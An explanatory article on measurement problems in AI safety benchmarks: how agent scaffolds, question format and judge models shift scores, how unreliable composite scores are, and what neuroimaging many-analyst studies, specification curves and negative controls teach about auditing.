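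Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and an equivalence margin of two percentage points, and lists the later changes to the plan. These included a different statistical model, a sixth AI model, and new sycophancy questions to replace the original ones, which turned out to test factual knowledge.

The table shows the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, compared with asking the model directly:

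| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

All three overall changes are significant after Holm correction, with p-values of 0.017 for both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold. Those two scaffolds also passed the equivalence test. A small nonzero change can pass both tests, because the significance test rejects a change of exactly zero and the equivalence test rejects a change of at least two points.

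ReAct's 90% interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30. It excludes zero, so the change is significant, and it lies entirely within the ±2 margin, so the change is also equivalent to zero within that margin. With about 15,000 answers per condition, the study could detect an effect smaller than the minimum Gringras had decided would matter. With a tenth as many questions, the interval would have run from about −2.2 to 0.7, and the change would have been neither significant nor equivalent.

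The significance of these small effects also depends on which models the analysis includes. Excluding Claude Opus 4.6, which Gringras had used to build much of the testing software, raises the p-values to 0.16 for ReAct and 0.086 for the multi-agent scaffold. The map-reduce effect remains highly significant, at −5.6 points.

Scores can be equivalent on average but differ for particular benchmarks or models. Only four of the 12 combinations of benchmark and scaffold passed the equivalence test separately. The multi-agent average of −0.8 combines a large fall on BBQ with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. Averaging over models hides even more variation. Map-reduce barely changed the overall sycophancy score, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An auditor who wants to claim that a scaffold is harmless for every model and benchmark has to test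 every combination of the two.

A lower score doesn't always mean more harmful behaviour either. The multi-agent scaffold's BBQ score fell because accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage contains the answer, while accuracy on questions with no clear answer rose slightly. In a separate experiment, instructions to check hard for bias made models more likely to say that the answer couldn't be determined, even when it could. BBQ counts that as a failure, although many people would call it excessive caution.

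### Question format

The large fall under map-reduce occurred partly because the questions changed. When the model split a multiple-choice question into parts, the parts usually left out the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

Gringras then tested the effect of format more directly. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each form once directly and once through a version of map-reduce that kept the whole question together, which gave 4,400 answers in total:

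| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form.

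These differences may reflect scoring as well as format, because software read the multiple-choice answers while a judge model scored the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could produce the same gains. The experiment was exploratory, though Gringras fixed its design before collecting the data. Under either explanation, auditors face the same practical problem, because a choice unrelated to the model can move its score by 5 to 20 points.

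### Reliability of a composite score

Developers and journalists often want a single safety score. Its reliability depends on whether a model that does well on some benchmarks also does well on others. Gringras measured this with a generalisability coefficient:

*G* = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(error))

Here σ²(model) is the variance in general safety, the part of a model's score that holds across benchmarks and scaffolds. σ²(error) is the variance that comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds tested. A *G* of 1 would mean that a different selection of benchmarks and scaffolds would give the models the same relative scores, and a *G* of 0 would mean that the composite measures nothing general about the models.

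The estimate of *G* was 0.251. The published figures imply that general safety varied between models with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while each model's strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks varied by about nine. Averaging four benchmarks reduces the second figure from nine to about 4.5, which is still larger than the variation in general safety. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise *G* to 0.51.

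The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the study doesn't show that composite scores are unreliable. It had complete data for only five models, too few to determine whether they are. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and including all six models by another method gives 0.37, with equally wide intervals. A developer who bases a release decision on a composite score would need better evidence that the score is reliable.

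### Prompts and scorers

Two benchmarks can disagree because they use different prompts or because they score answers differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two causes with a crossed design, pairing the scorer from each of five benchmarks with the prompts from all five. The benchmarks' harm categories all draw on AI companies' usage policies. A scorer includes the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe.

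Thirteen models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers. Differences between scorers on a set of prompts therefore can't come from random variation in what the models wrote.

The share of answers rated unsafe can depend heavily on the scorer. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the benchmark's own scorer when they compared rankings, because a scorer that rates almost every answer unsafe can't distinguish between models.

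A model's unsafe rate typically varied by a standard deviation of 15.5 points when the scorer changed, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed. Scorers mattered more than prompts for only eight of the 13 models (one-sided p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The evidence that scorers matter a great deal is much stronger than the evidence that they matter more than prompts.

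The ranking of the models changed between benchmarks, which wouldn't happen if a strict scorer raised every model's unsafe rate by the same amount. The models that kept nearly the same rank were mostly the safest and the least safe. Models in the middle moved more, and one that its makers had adapted for finance spanned nine of the 13 positions. A buyer choosing between two middling models could find that two benchmarks rank them in opposite orders.

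Agreement also depended on the harm category. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked the models in the same category, and how one benchmark ranked them in different categories:

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
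| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

On average, models' privacy rankings in one benchmark correlated more strongly with their rankings on other harms in that benchmark than with their privacy rankings in other benchmarks. The benchmarks apparently use "privacy" to mean different things. For example, some scorers flag a general explanation of how data breaches expose personal information, while others flag only detailed instructions.

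Thirteen models are too few for fine distinctions between correlations, so the small differences for fraud and physical harm mean little. Three of the 13 had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and including such obviously unsafe models makes it easier for benchmarks to agree. The low correlations for privacy are more informative, because the benchmarks disagreed despite these easy cases. Until someone explains the disagreement, an auditor shouldn't pool privacy results from several benchmarks as if they measured the same thing.

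### Seventy analyses of one set of brain scans

Brain-imaging researchers have tested how much their analysis choices matter by giving many teams the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) sent 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles in the scanner. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions and reported whether each one held after correction across the whole brain.

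No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their conclusions differed:

| Hypotheses | Teams that reported a significant result |
|---|---|
| One | 84.3% |
| Five | 21.4% to 37.1% |
| Three | 5.7% |

On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. At least four teams found support for each of the nine hypotheses. A researcher who wanted a significant result for any one of them could therefore have found a method that a working laboratory had used to get it.

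The teams disagreed even though all of them had corrected for multiple tests. Differences in how they corrected did not fully explain the disagreement, because the results still varied to a similar degree when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to every team's map. The smoothness of the maps was the strongest predictor of a significant result. Smoothness depended partly on how much a team deliberately blurred its images, but also on other steps, such as the correction for head movement.

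The teams' maps were more alike than their conclusions. For each hypothesis, most teams produced unthresholded maps that had strong positive correlations with one another. Similar maps can lead to opposite conclusions if one result falls just above a threshold and another just below it. When the researchers combined the maps, they found support for four of the hypotheses, three of which most teams had rejected. Combining the maps averages out differences between analysts but not chance differences between participants, because every team analyzed data from the same 108 people.

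Some of the variation came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were nearly the reverse of the other teams' maps, and four of those seven had failed to separate the brain's response to possible gains from its general activity during the task. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) argue in *One data set, many analysts* that avoidable pitfalls contribute to the disagreement in studies of this kind. If so, the 20% overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. But readers of a single paper usually can't tell whether the analysis was careful.

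### Crossed designs

Comparing seventy teams that differ in dozens of ways can show that choices matter, but it can't reliably identify which ones. A crossed design can do this because it changes one choice while holding the others fixed. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides brain-imaging results for this kind of comparison, from 24 analysis methods applied to the same 1,080 people.

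In AI testing, an auditor can easily apply several scorers to the same stored answers without running the models again. The auditor could then report a difference between two models only if it appears under several scorers. Agreement between scorers is stronger evidence when the scorers are less alike. Three of the five scorers in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study used the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, so they could share its mistakes.

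### Specification curves

A specification curve covers choices in the analysis. The researcher lists the defensible options, runs every combination, and plots the results from smallest to largest. Gringras varied three choices: which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three) and how to treat answers the software couldn't read (two). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses:

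| Scaffold | Significant results in 18 analyses |
|---|---|
| Map-reduce | 18 |
| Multi-agent | 15 |
| ReAct | 12 |

Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 analyses, by between 27% and 49%. The analyses reuse most of the same answers, so they aren't independent confirmations and show only that the conclusion doesn't depend on those three choices. In a wider set of 256 analyses of map-reduce, 233 showed a significant fall in safety.

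A specification curve can't reveal an error that all its analyses share. In a side experiment, Gringras's software sometimes treated the word "I" at the start of an answer as the choice of option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds. The gap shrank to 15 points after Gringras fixed the error. The error didn't show up in the curve, and Gringras found it by reading the answers beside their scores.

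*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states that a brain-imaging researcher who combines many analyses has to assume that each one is valid. The researcher should therefore leave out any analysis with a known mistake, however much variety it adds.

### Checking judges against human labels

Judges need testing because a poor scorer can reverse a finding. Gringras first classified refusals by keyword search, then switched to a judge model. One of DeepSeek's scores fell by 14.2 points under the keyword method but rose by 3.6 under the judge. Keyword scoring would have made four of five exploratory findings false, reversed or exaggerated.

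A second judge model agreed with the first on 94.7% of the answers it checked. This is some evidence against careless errors, but two judges can share a bias, and Gringras acknowledges that blind scoring by people would be a stronger check. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend testing judges on current models' answers, separately for each harm category, because a judge that scored older models' answers well may misjudge those of newer models.

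Human labels also let an auditor correct the measured rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

*p* = (measured rate − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose people check 500 of model A's safe answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged five. The estimate of *F* is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the judge catches every unsafe answer, a measured rate of 6% could correspond to a true rate from 3.8% to 5.7%. Sampling error with 20,000 prompts adds only about 0.3 percentage points in each direction. Another 2,000 human labels would therefore narrow the range far more than another 20,000 prompts.

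The labels have to cover each model separately, because a judge's average accuracy can hide a bias against one of them. They should also include answers the judge passed as safe, so that the auditor can find out how many unsafe ones the judge missed. In categories such as privacy, where people disagree about what counts as harm, the auditor needs to settle the definition before labelling starts.

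### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which the researcher expects no effect, so any effect suggests a fault in the measurement. Gringras expected scaffolds to make no difference on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered scores by about 19 points. This drop helped reveal the missing answer options.

The questions about AI facts served as a second control. In the main study, which used 500 of them, no scaffold significantly lowered any model's score. In the format experiment, the difference of −1.0 points came from only ten questions, and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15. Ten questions are too few to rule out a scoring bias as large as the differences on BBQ and TruthfulQA.

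As a simple control, an auditor can enter the same model twice under different names. If the two copies differ significantly more often than expected by chance, something in the procedure is wrong. This control wouldn't reveal a judge's bias against one model's writing style, because both copies would write in the same style. To look for that bias, the auditor could give every model harmless questions, have people confirm that the answers are safe, and compare how often the judge flags each model's answers.
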